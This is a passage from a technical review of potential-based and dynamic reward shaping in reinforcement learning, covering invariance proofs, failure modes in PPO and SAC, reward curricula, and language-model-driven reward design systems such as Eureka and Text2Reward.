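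$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, the $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ from the second cancels its counterpart in the third, and so on. After $N$ steps only the two ends remain:

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

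If the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the first of these goes to zero. The shaping return is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. The agent cannot change where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank.

The same argument works from any state. As Klassen notes, the value of every state and action falls by $\Phi(s)$ under every policy, not just the best one. Advantages therefore stay the same, and a policy that is within 1 point of the best before shaping is still within 1 point afterwards. Klassen's proof covers finitely many states and actions, but the cancellation works just as well for joint angles and torques. It does need four things:

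- The potential depends on the state alone. A bonus for choosing a low torque, for example, isn't a potential.
- The shaping term uses the same discount factor as the learner.
- The potential stays fixed during training. Potentials that change with time need a separate argument.
- The potential is zero wherever an episode ends, if episodes end at all.

A vision model's score of a camera image can meet the first condition even though the image shows only part of the state. If a given state always produces the same image and score, the score is a function of the state, and the potentials cancel as usual. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which uses such a score as the potential for eight manipulation tasks, therefore seems too cautious in concluding that the guarantee does not apply because the image is partial.

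*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potential shaping to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the heights of the two ends, not on the path, so walking in a loop can't produce a net gain in energy.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a shaping term without the potential form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a term may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a designer who knows how likely each outcome of an action is can move reward between those outcomes without changing the action's average reward, which is one of the harmless changes that Skalse and colleagues list. The potential form is necessary only when the designer wants a guarantee without knowing the environment's dynamics.

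Shaping preserves the best policy under the task reward as given, even if that reward is wrong. Suppose a robot arm earns 5 points for touching a target but 10 for hovering beside it forever. If its starting potential is $-10$, shaping raises these returns to 15 and 20, so hovering still earns 5 more. No choice of potential can fix this, because a potential that could reverse this order could also reverse the order under a correct reward.

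### Setting a potential by hand

Ng and colleagues recommended choosing a $\Phi$ that approximates the value function of the best policy. If the approximation were perfect, every state would have an optimal value of zero under the shaped reward, and the agent could recognise a good action from its immediate reward alone.

In one of their experiments, an agent crossing a grid lost 1 point per step, and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the agent's progress at about 0.8 squares per step and set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Another grid had flags to collect in order. There they estimated the length of the whole trip and multiplied it by the fraction remaining, judged from the number of flags collected. Both estimates are crude, but each takes only a few lines of code.

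The same method works for an arm that loses 1 point per step until it touches the target. If the arm can move about 1 cm per step, a reasonable potential is minus its distance from the target in centimetres.

### Why standing still can earn a reward

This potential has an odd property. At 10 cm from the target, $\Phi = -10$. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the arm stays where it is, the shaping term is

$$0.99 \times (-10) - (-10) = +0.1$$

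So the arm earns 0.1 points per step for doing nothing. It still earns about 0.05 points if it backs away by half a millimetre in a step.

The theorem still holds because standing still earns the same discounted shaping reward as any other course of action. An arm that stands still forever receives 0.1 points per step, for a discounted total of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ points. An arm that could jump to the target in one step would receive all 10 points at once and nothing afterwards, and an arm that moves there gradually collects the 10 points along the way.

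A partly trained agent hasn't learned this yet. Suppose the shaping term is the arm's only reward until it touches the target, and the critic starts with an estimate of zero for every action. Standing still earns 0.1, so once the agent has tried it, the critic rates it above any untried action. Moving 1 cm closer would earn 1.09, but the agent can only learn this by trying it, and it may keep standing still until then.

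Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this happens in Q-learning, a simpler algorithm that keeps an estimate of $q$ for each action. The first update raises an action's estimate if its shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)$ times the initial estimate. With an initial estimate of 10, the threshold is 0.1, and standing still leaves the estimate unchanged. With an initial estimate of 0, standing still raises it. Positive potentials have the opposite problem. At $\Phi = +10$, standing still earns a reward of −0.1, and any improvement too small to outweigh the discount is also penalized. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the potential must rise by about 1% in a step before the agent receives a positive reward. A robot that receives many commands a second moves only slightly between them, so much of its progress can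 be too small to earn a positive reward.

Even the ideal potential can fail, depending on the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko used the exact optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With initial estimates of zero, the agent quickly learned good routes but took longer to become reliable. With initial estimates of $-1$ or $1$, it hadn't converged after 100,000 steps.

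They suggest adding a constant to the potential so that its shaping rewards match the initial estimates. This helped in several tests, all with discrete actions. However, the potential must still be zero at the end of an episode, so a large constant creates a large reward or penalty for ending it. In one grid task, some runs learned quickly, while others kept returning to a square where the time limit had once expired, because the shift rewarded every ending.

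### Errors that stop the potentials from cancelling

The leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ did no harm on the bicycle track because every episode ended at the same goal. With several possible endings, it can reverse the agent's preference between them. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with a good ending, which has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and a bad ending, which has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. At $\gamma = 0.99$, entering the good ending earns about 110 and entering the bad one earns 990.

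Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode stops, even if it stops because of a time limit. Some learners, however, treat a time limit as an interruption and add the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. A trained critic's estimate already contains $-\Phi(s_N)$, which cancels the potential term left over from shaping, so for these learners the potential should keep its normal value at a time limit.

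Setting the final potential to zero also limits how large the potential can usefully be just before the end. Suppose the success flag is worth 1 point and the potential next to the target is 5. The last move then earns $1 - 5 = -4$. The full return is still correct, since the arm collected those 5 points on the way, but an untrained critic receives a penalty when the arm succeeds. Müller and Kudenko show that with a success flag of 1 and initial estimates of zero, the potential should stay between 0 and 1.

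If the shaping term uses a discount $\gamma_F$ that differs from the learner's $\gamma$, each step carries an extra reward of $(\gamma_F - \gamma)\Phi(s')$, which doesn't cancel. Some designers accept this because setting $\gamma_F = 1$ removes the shaping reward for standing still. If the learner uses $\gamma = 0.99$, 1% of the next state's potential then becomes an ordinary reward for being in that state.

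Clipping rewards can again let an agent gain reward by going in circles, as the bicycle did. If each reward is limited to between $-10$ and $10$, an agent that gains 15 points of potential in three small moves and loses them in one large move is penalised only 10 points for the large move, so it gains $15 - 10 = 5$ points per loop. The Go1's capped progress term has the same fault, because the robot lost little reward by lunging away and gained more by walking back. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation, replay buffers and learned critics among the parts of modern training systems that complicate the classical guarantee.

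### How much of the signal reaches PPO

Even when the potentials cancel correctly, shaping may not help PPO, because PPO estimates an action's value by summing rewards over many later steps, and the intermediate potentials cancel within that sum. SAC's critic learns from one transition at a time, so it receives each shaping term separately.

In PPO the loss is usually partial. Most implementations blend short and long lookaheads using a parameter $\lambda$, where 0 means one step and 1 means the whole episode. If the critic is untrained and outputs zero everywhere, shaping changes the estimated advantage of an action taken in $s_0$ by

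$$-\Phi(s_0) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\left[\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\lambda\,\Phi(s_2) + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\Phi(s_3) + \dots\right]$$

The term $-\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every action, so only the bracketed part can guide the policy. At $\lambda = 0$, that part is $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, the discounted potential of the next state. At $\lambda = 1$, it vanishes. With the common settings $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is roughly an average of the potentials over the next 17 steps, or a third of a second for an arm that receives 50 commands a second. This average still indicates whether the arm is heading toward states with higher potential, but it gives less information about which command was responsible.

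This help also disappears as the critic improves, because a potential can speed up PPO only while the critic is wrong. Once the critic has learned the shaped values exactly, it outputs the original value minus $\Phi$, and the potentials in its outputs cancel those in the shaping terms. PPO then computes the same advantages as it would with an exact critic and no shaping.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential shaping leaves the average update unchanged in policy-gradient methods that use complete returns, though it can make individual updates noisier. A potential close to the true value function may reduce the noise instead, but PPO already subtracts a learned value estimate to do this.

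### Measured gains and failures in continuous control

The clearest benefit of potentials so far is that they are easier to tune. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to run with PPO. They added three common shaping rewards, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs, either directly or as potentials. Ten runs of each version, and ten without shaping, reached similar performance. Potentials sped up learning only slightly, but the variance between runs was 0.95 with potentials, compared with 1.91 with direct shaping and 2.03 with no shaping.

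Jeon and colleagues then varied each shaping weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance barely changed with potential-based shaping. With large direct rewards, the robot earned shaping reward at the expense of running, and the reward for an upright torso hurt performance most because a running body naturally sways and leans. At the tuned weights, the robot trained with direct rewards ran with its body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the rewarded height, while the robot trained with potentials settled at 0.639 metres.

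Their result isn't a clean test of the theorem, because they gave up strict invariance by using $\gamma_F = 1$ with a learner discount factor of 0.99. They did this because discounting inside the shaping term made training unstable. The robots without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inward, and adding potentials corrected this. If all the runs had found the best policy and the guarantee had held exactly, potentials should have made no such difference. More likely, the unshaped robots had settled into a mediocre gait that kept them from falling early in training, and the potentials steered learning away from it.

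A potential-based term leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026), in *PPO vs. SAC*, trained two simulated robot arms to reach separate targets and hold the right position and angle at the same time. The reward gave points at every step for being close to the targets, plus 300 for finishing. An earlier version also gave a bonus at every step for each completed part of the task, and the policy learned to oscillate near the success boundary to collect it. Even without that bonus, PPO hovered a few centimetres from the targets. It succeeded in 7% of episodes, against 79% for SAC, yet collected about four times as much reward per episode.

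PPO hovered like the arm described earlier, but apparently for a different reason, since finishing would have given it a higher return. It collected roughly 2.5 points per step. Hovering forever at that rate is worth about 250 points at PPO's discount factor of 0.99, somewhat less than the 300 for finishing. At $\gamma = 0.97$ it is worth only 83, yet PPO retrained with that setting still succeeded just 4% of the time. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu argue that PPO reached the goal too rarely to learn from its successes, since it discards each batch after a few passes, while SAC can replay the same success many times.

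Replacing the closeness rewards with a potential removed the steady reward for hovering, but success fell from 84% to 54% for SAC and from 10% to zero for PPO. Each comparison used a single random seed, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little, but their direction is plausible. A potential doesn't show the agent how to perform the last, precise movement, and the steady reward had apparently been helping SAC to find it.

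In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) found no reliable gain from shaping with a perfect potential. Their agent plays a broker that must choose how fast to trade at each of 5,000 steps. The best policy and value function for this problem are known exactly, so they gave PPO the optimal value function as its potential. Across five seeds, the average payoff rose by 1.57, with a 95% interval from $-5.00$ to 8.14, and only three of the five runs improved.

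The policy network was large enough, since the same kind of network could copy the best actions when Wong and Campajola trained it on them directly. The weak point was the critic, which could not reliably rank actions that differed only slightly. The potential also increased the spread of the rewards by about 75%, probably because random changes in customer orders move the optimal value at every step, whatever the broker does. These movements average out over many episodes, but in a single batch they can hide the small differences between trading rates that PPO needs to detect.

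## Changing the reward while the policy trains

A fixed shaping term gives the same guidance at the end of training as at the start, though an arm that touches its target every time needs less help than one that has never touched it. Dynamic shaping revises the extra term as training goes on. In Bahrpeyma's notation, the agent trains on

$$R'_k = R + F_{\theta_k}, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, \mathcal{I}_{k+1})$$

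where $R$ is the task reward, $F$ is the shaping term and $\theta_k$ holds its parameters after $k$ revisions. The update rule $U$ computes new parameters from new information $\mathcal{I}_{k+1}$, such as the number of steps trained so far, the recent success rate or the critic's latest estimates. If $\theta_k$ is the weight on a bonus for being near the target, for example, $U$ might cut it by a tenth whenever the success rate rises by five points.

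A reward can switch goals partway through an episode and still be fixed. Suppose a robot must open a drawer and take out a cup. The shaping term rewards closeness to the handle until the drawer is open, then closeness to the cup. If the state includes whether the drawer is open, this reward is fixed, and the theorem about fixed potentials applies provided the shaping term is potential-based.

Some methods replace $R$ altogether, for instance with a reward model refitted to new preferences or reward code that a language model rewrites. Bahrpeyma distinguishes these from dynamic shaping because the theorems about preserving the optimal policy for $R$ no longer apply directly when training stops using $R$.

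### Schedules that remove or add terms

The simplest dynamic reward multiplies a shaping term by a weight that falls to zero on a schedule. By the end, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so flaws in the shaping term no longer affect the reward. The policy may not recover from them, though. A robot arm that has learned to hover for a bonus may have nearly stopped exploring by the time the bonus disappears.

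A reward curriculum can also add terms. Designers usually want a robot to move smoothly as well as finish its task, but an untrained robot can avoid all penalties for jerky movement by not moving. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) therefore splits training into two stages, the first with only the task terms and the second with the penalties added. The second stage uses the full reward the designer wants, which ordinary training would use from the start.

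*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) describes an earlier version that switches stages automatically. It was built on SAC and on TD3, another off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. In experiments that reset either the network weights or the replay buffer at the switch, keeping the weights mattered more than keeping the buffer. The main benefit apparently came from starting the second stage with a policy that could already do the task.

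### Potentials that change with time

If the shaping term is potential-based, fading it carelessly can break the cancellation that makes it safe. Suppose state A has potential 0, state B has potential 10, and there is no discounting. An agent earns 10 by moving from A to B. If the schedule then halves the shaping weight, returning to A subtracts only 5, so the agent gains 5 from the loop.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed how to avoid this. Their shaping term is

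$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

where $t$ is the time at which the agent arrived in $s$ and $t'$ the time at which it arrived in $s'$. On leaving a state, the agent pays back the potential that it received on arriving, even if the potential has changed since. In the example, moving back to A costs 10 and the loop earns nothing.

The shaping terms then cancel over an episode, as they do for a fixed potential, and leave only $-\Phi(s_0,t_0)$. No policy can change this term, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The earlier conditions on endless episodes and final states still apply. If the designer changes the potential only between episodes, the ranking is preserved automatically, because each episode has a single fixed potential.

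Before this proof, some researchers had argued that an agent could not converge until its potential did. Devlin and Kudenko tested agents with random potentials that never converged, to demonstrate that the guarantee still held. The test shows that a changing potential can be harmless, but random potentials contain no useful advice, so it provides little evidence about whether changing one helps.

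They also proved that a changing potential can affect Q-learning in ways that starting estimates cannot reproduce. A fixed potential has exactly the same effect as starting every estimate at $\Phi(s)$. If the potential of a state rises halfway through training, only the actions that lead to that state get the larger reward, and only when the agent next tries them. This can reorder the agent's estimates and redirect its exploration at any time, but it doesn't change the agent's eventual goal.

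It is easy to claim the guarantee for a method that lacks it. Bahrpeyma gives the example of dynamic potential-based advice, a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues that learns a value function for any kind of advice and uses it as a potential. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method can change the best policy, and that correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit in their tests.

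### Potentials from the agent's own value estimates

A changing potential has to come from somewhere. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a constant $\eta$:

$$\Phi^{(n)}(s) = \eta\,\max_a Q^{(n)}(s,a)$$

Here $Q^{(n)}$ is the estimate of $q$ after $n$ updates. The designer has to choose only one number and change one line of code.

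Suppose $\eta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.99$, and a step with no task reward leads from a state with an estimated value of 0 to one with an estimated value of 5. The target of an ordinary update would be $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$. Shaping with a potential of $\eta$ times the estimated value adds $0.99 \times 10 - 0 = 9.90$. The error is then 14.85, three times as large, so higher value estimates spread back to earlier states faster. As the first state's estimate rises, so does the potential subtracted when the agent leaves it, and the estimate still settles at 4.95.

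Adamczyk and colleagues proved that, in this simple form of value learning, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $1+\eta$ and dividing all rewards by $1+\eta$. Learning $q$ with a network adds a further penalty on large advantages. Their video-game experiments used the same learning rate for every $\eta$, so some of the gain there may come simply from larger steps.

The convergence proof covers only $\eta$ between $-1$ and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the upper limit is about 0.005, but the best value on 40 Atari games was around 2, about 400 times larger. One likely reason is that the proof assumes each update replaces the old estimate completely, while each update to a network changes the estimate only slightly, which allows a larger $\eta$. In a small grid world with $\gamma = 0.8$, values about three times the proven limit worked best and cut the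 number of updates by roughly 20%.

On Atari, the typical score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. With $\eta$ chosen separately for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 of the 40 games and fell in 6. For continuous control, Adamczyk and colleagues combined the method with TD3 on a pendulum swing-up task, and average performance over 20 runs per setting again improved. They could not search an infinite set of actions for the maximum value, so they used the value of the action the policy had sampled.

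Training systems often keep a second, slower-changing copy of the critic, called a target network, to stabilize learning. Bahrpeyma suggests computing the potential from this copy. Adamczyk and colleagues also expected this to help, but found that performance was much better with the fast-changing critic. The reason remains unclear.

### Bonuses from success rates

Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, use the agent's record of success and failure. For every state they estimate $N_S$, how often it appeared in successful attempts, and $N_F$, how often it appeared in failed ones. The agent's reward is then

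$$R(s) + \lambda f(x), \qquad x \sim \text{Beta}(N_S+1,\,N_F+1)$$

The method samples a success rate between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution based on the counts, rescales it with $f$, and weights the resulting bonus by $\lambda$.

| Record of the state | Average success rate drawn | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| Never visited | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0 successes, 8 failures | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 30 successes, 10 failures | 0.74 | 0.07 |

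Early in training, almost every visited state has a record of failure, so unvisited states earn a larger bonus and the agent explores. As the counts of successes and failures grow, the random draws that set the bonus vary less, and the bonus favours states that tend to precede success. In continuous control, a robot arm never visits exactly the same state twice, so Ma and colleagues let nearby states add to each other's counts, with closer states adding more.

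This bonus isn't a potential, so adding it may change which policy is best. An arm might linger near its target to collect the bonus, like the hovering arm described earlier. If it therefore never touches the target, the episodes count as failures, which lowers the success rate of the states near the target and shrinks the bonus. A fixed bonus wouldn't shrink in this way. But this correction is crude, because it also shrinks the bonus for an arm that passes through those states on its way to the target.

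Ma and colleagues tested the method, built on SAC, on tasks that give a reward of 1 only when the agent reaches the final objective. Over ten runs per setting, the method scored 94.9 on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to stand up, against 31.6 for plain SAC. On a robot-arm pushing task, it scored 167.1 and plain SAC scored 0. The closest competing method was ReLara, in which a second learning agent produces the extra reward. ReLara scored 90.5 on the standing task and 166.9 on the pushing task, but it did better on a reaching task, where it scored 187.9 against 170.2 for Ma and colleagues' method and 156.5 for plain SAC. Their method learned less well when it used the success rate itself instead of a random draw. It also learned less well when it stored every visited state, because its estimates became too confident too soon.

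### Two-level optimisation

Success rates and value estimates may reward the wrong things. Two-level methods check the extra reward against the task reward and adjust it accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a simple version from Hu and colleagues (2020), who multiply a given shaping term by a learned weight:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a)\,F(s,a)$$

$z$ can be large in states where the shaping term helps and zero or negative in states where it hurts.

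Gupta and colleagues developed a more general version in 2023. Their agent trains on a blend of the task reward $r$ and the designer's auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta_1(s,a) + \theta_2(s)\,r(s,a) + \theta_3(s)\,r_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$$

In the inner loop, an ordinary learning algorithm looks for the policy $\pi_{\theta,g}$ with the highest expected return under this blend, using a discount factor $g$ that is also adjustable:

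$$\pi_{\theta,g} \approx \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t g^t\, r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The outer loop chooses the blend and the discount factor by how well the resulting policy does on the task reward:

$$\max_{\theta,\,g} \; J(\pi_{\theta,g}) - \lambda g$$

Here $J$ is the expected return under the task reward with its usual discount. The term $-\lambda g$ favours short horizons. A policy trained over a short horizon can achieve a high $J$ only if the blended reward gives it prompt and useful feedback. Without this term, ignoring the auxiliary reward could be as good a solution as using it well.

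The hard part is working out how a change in $\theta$ would affect a policy that took thousands of updates to train. Gupta and colleagues avoid retracing those updates by using an implicit gradient. Let $w$ be the policy's weights and $\Delta(w,\theta)$ the update that the inner algorithm makes to them. When training has converged, $\Delta = 0$. If $\theta$ changes slightly, $w$ has to shift by just enough to keep $\Delta$ at zero, which gives

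$$\frac{dw}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}A, \qquad H = \frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial w}, \quad A = \frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}$$

Multiplying this by the effect of $w$ on $J$ gives the direction in which to change $\theta$.

For example, suppose the policy has a single weight, its speed $w$. The task return is $-(w-2)^2$, so the best speed is 2, but an auxiliary term $-\theta w^2$ penalizes speed. The inner update is $\Delta = -2(w-2) - 2\theta w$, and with $\theta = 1$ the policy settles at $w = 1$. At this point, the derivative of $\Delta$ is $H = -4$ with respect to $w$ and $A = -2$ with respect to $\theta$, so $dw/d\theta = -A/H = -0.5$. The task return rises at a rate of 2 per unit of speed, so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$. The outer loop therefore lowers $\theta$ to increase the task return.

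With a real network, $H$ is a huge matrix, so Gupta and colleagues approximate its inverse with a short series of products, which keeps memory and computation proportional to the number of weights. The method still assumes that the inner training has converged, which is only roughly true in practice.

They tested it with deliberately harmful auxiliary rewards. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agent received the auxiliary reward for copying either a good policy or a very bad one. In MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent received it either for doing so or simply for going fast.

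| Task and auxiliary reward | Fixed sum | Two-level blend | Difference of auxiliary rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, copy a good policy | 498.9 | 487.2 | 9.0 |
| CartPole, copy a bad policy | 9.0 | 475.5 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar, copy a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, go fast | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The method in the last column imitates potential shaping, but the theorem doesn't apply because these auxiliary rewards depend on the action. If the agent takes the recommended action twice in a row, it receives $\gamma$ times the bonus minus the bonus, which is a small penalty. In CartPole, this penalty discouraged the recommended actions whether the advice was good or bad.

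In the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, the task reward was forward movement and the auxiliary reward was a torque penalty. Every method learned with the normal penalty, but when the penalty was quadrupled, only the two-level methods made progress over 15 trials. The outer loop can correct the auxiliary reward but not a mistake in the task reward. Because it measures only forward movement, it will weaken a torque penalty that slows the robot down, even if the designer wants gentle movements.

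### One transition with an out-of-date reward

These methods all run inside a training system that may assume a constant reward. In the earlier example, the arm loses 1 point per step until it touches its target. It now also has a shaping potential of $-w$ times its distance from the target in centimetres. With $w = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from 10 cm to 9 cm earns a shaping reward of $0.99 \times (-9) + 10 = 1.09$. After subtracting the 1-point step penalty, SAC stores a reward of 0.09 in its replay buffer. If the designer later reduces $w$ to 0.2 and SAC samples this transition again, the stored reward is still 0.09.

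| Treatment of the stored transition | Shaping reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old reward | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Recompute both potentials | 0.22 | −0.78 |
| Recompute only the potential at 9 cm | 8.22 | 7.22 |

If stored transitions keep their old reward, the critic learns from a mixture of two reward formulas. Updating only one of the two potentials is much worse, because it gives a one-centimetre movement an unearned 8 points. Recomputing both gives the right reward under the current formula. Ma and colleagues similarly store only the task reward and compute the bonus whenever SAC samples a transition. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* stores two rewards with each transition, so that data from the first stage remain usable in the second.

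Even with the right reward, the critic's estimates are out of date at first. Suppose the critic was exact before the change. Its estimates then included $+9$ at 9 cm and $+10$ at 10 cm, because shaping shifts every value by minus the potential. They should now include only $+1.8$ and $+2$. Until the critic adjusts, its estimates are too high at both positions, and more so at the farther one. For an arm that moves 1 cm per step, the estimated benefit of moving closer rather than standing still at 10 cm falls from 0.90 to 0.11. If the designer had switched the potential off completely, the estimated benefit would have fallen to $-0.09$, favoring standing still. This is a good reason to fade a potential gradually. PPO's value network goes out of date in the same way.

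Bahrpeyma considers several remedies, such as changing the potential only occasionally and emptying the buffer each time, which wastes data. None of them preserves the original rewards, the cancellation and a steady target for the critic all at once without a drawback. The review found no controlled study of which of the three matters most.

Reward normalisation can also undo a change. Many training systems divide rewards by a running estimate of how much they vary. Suppose a bonus typically varies by 10 points and the task reward by 1, so the system divides both by about 10. If the designer doubles the bonus, the divisor doubles too, so the bonus the agent receives stays the same size while the task reward shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05. Fading the bonus to zero makes the task reward about ten times larger. With SAC and a fixed weight on entropy, that alone would change how much the agent explores.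 Potentials also no longer cancel exactly if the divisor drifts. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task reward and the shaping term separately, and perhaps normalising them separately.

### Experiments comparing fixed and changing rewards

Beating an unshaped agent is weak evidence for changing the reward during training, since a good fixed shaping term might do as well. Bahrpeyma recommends also comparing against the best available fixed potential and against the same method after its adjustments are frozen. For a learned bonus, the frozen test could consist of training a new agent from scratch on the final bonus. If that agent learned just as well, the final bonus itself would explain the gain, and changing it during training would be unnecessary.

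Reward curricula come closest to passing this test, because their final reward is the designer's full reward and the comparison agent trains on that reward throughout. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* reports that the two-stage curriculum consistently did better than this fixed reward on simulated locomotion, manipulation and mobile-robot tasks, and was less sensitive to the weights on the penalties. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, the curriculum's advantage grew with the weight on the penalties. When the penalties interfered with the task, the agent with the fixed reward sometimes learned only to avoid them. A fixed reward should therefore do nearly as well as a curriculum when the penalties have low weights.

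In the two-level experiments, a fixed sum of the two rewards did as well as the changing blend, or slightly better, whenever the auxiliary reward was helpful. The changing blend had its large gains when the advice was harmful or the torque penalty was too large. A designer who noticed either problem could have removed the advice or reduced the penalty by hand, so the method is most useful when nobody knows in advance whether the auxiliary reward helps. The comparison also doesn't show whether the blend has to keep changing, since a new agent trained on the final blend might have done equally well.

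The evidence for the other two methods is less direct. Adamczyk and colleagues trained every setting for 10 million steps on Atari, but their baseline had no shaping, and the game-by-game results compare it with the best of six values of $\eta$. They proved that no fixed potential produces the same updates as theirs, but a fixed potential might still work as well. Ma and colleagues compared their method with seven other shaping methods and three standard algorithms. The other shaping methods all used exploration bonuses or a second agent, so the tests don't show how a simple hand-written distance reward would have done.

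Bahrpeyma also cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who use a teacher program to adjust the weights of auxiliary rewards as a driving policy improves. They report better results than with hand-designed rewards, both in simulated navigation and on a real off-road vehicle. This comparison is more practical than most, but it too depends on how carefully the hand-designed reward was tuned.

Methods that adjust the reward by measured performance generally give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Among the additive methods that Bahrpeyma classified, six that draw on the agent's experience have such a guarantee, but none that adjust by performance do. The review followed citations rather than searching systematically, so it may have missed exceptions. In principle, an outer loop could adjust a potential instead of a free-form bonus, using Devlin and Kudenko's pairing to preserve the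 guarantee. But no general result relates how fast the potential changes to the stability or speed of learning, so designers still choose the rate by trial and error.

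## Revising reward code between training runs with language models

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error usually revise it between training runs. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to automate this cycle, because they can read a simulator's code and write a reward as a short Python function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls the cycle iterative reward design, whether a person or a model does the editing. The reward stays fixed within each run, so a learner that starts from scratch avoids the outdated replay buffers and critics that result from revising a reward during training, but each new reward requires a full training run.

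### One round of the loop

One recorded round comes from Eureka, an early system of this kind, on Meta-World's button-pressing task:

1. The language model read the task description and the environment's code, without the environment's own reward, and wrote eight candidate rewards.
2. All eight passed an automatic check for coding errors.
3. PPO trained one policy under each candidate for a million steps.
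4. The benchmark graded the policies. The best pressed the button in 89% of episodes and the worst in none.
5. Eureka kept the best program and discarded the other seven. It showed the model how the program's components, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training, and the model wrote a revised version.

The same model wrote all eight programs from the same instructions, so a designer who asked for only one would be relying on luck. Some of the spread may also come from chance in training, since each program was used in only one training run.

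In the notation of the reward design problem, the language model proposes candidate rewards $R$, and the grade in step 4 is the fitness $F$. Supervised methods use the benchmark score as the grade, while unsupervised methods don't have access to that score and need another way to grade candidates.

### Eureka and Text2Reward

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 16 candidate reward functions per round for five rounds, and they repeated this search five times for each task. The resulting rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. The PPO settings favored the expert rewards, but Eureka had the advantage of choosing among up to 400 candidates per task by the same score used in the comparison.

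The record of reward components matters because a success rate alone doesn't show what to change. If a policy succeeds in 20% of episodes, the fault could lie in any term. If the record shows that the distance term reached its maximum early and the grasp term stayed at zero, the language model can focus on the grasp term. When Ma and colleagues removed this record and left only the task score, Eureka's average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

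Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few successful ones correlated negatively. Starting the search from an expert's reward improved the result on every task tested, even when that reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a formula.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a person's feedback instead of a benchmark to guide revisions. Their language model writes reward code from a compact outline of the environment. After training, a user watches a video of the policy and types a comment, and the model rewrites the code. Even without comments, the rewards did about as well as expert ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Two rounds of comments raised one cube-stacking policy's success rate from almost zero to nearly 100%, although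 reward programs that started out worse improved less.

Comments can also specify what an instruction left out. A four-legged robot told to lie down learned to lie on its back, and a sentence about which way its torso should face corrected this. Ma and colleagues also tried written feedback with Eureka to train a humanoid to run. Most of 20 users preferred the resulting gait to the one from the automatic search, even though it was slower and therefore scored lower on the task, which was scored by speed.

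### Screening a reward before training on it

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, tried to avoid wasted training runs. Their system, CARD, writes one reward per round and first tests it on trajectories stored from earlier rounds. Ideally, every successful trajectory $\tau^+$ should score higher per step than every failed trajectory $\tau^-$:

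$$\min_{\tau^+} \frac{1}{|\tau^+|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau^-} \frac{1}{|\tau^-|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

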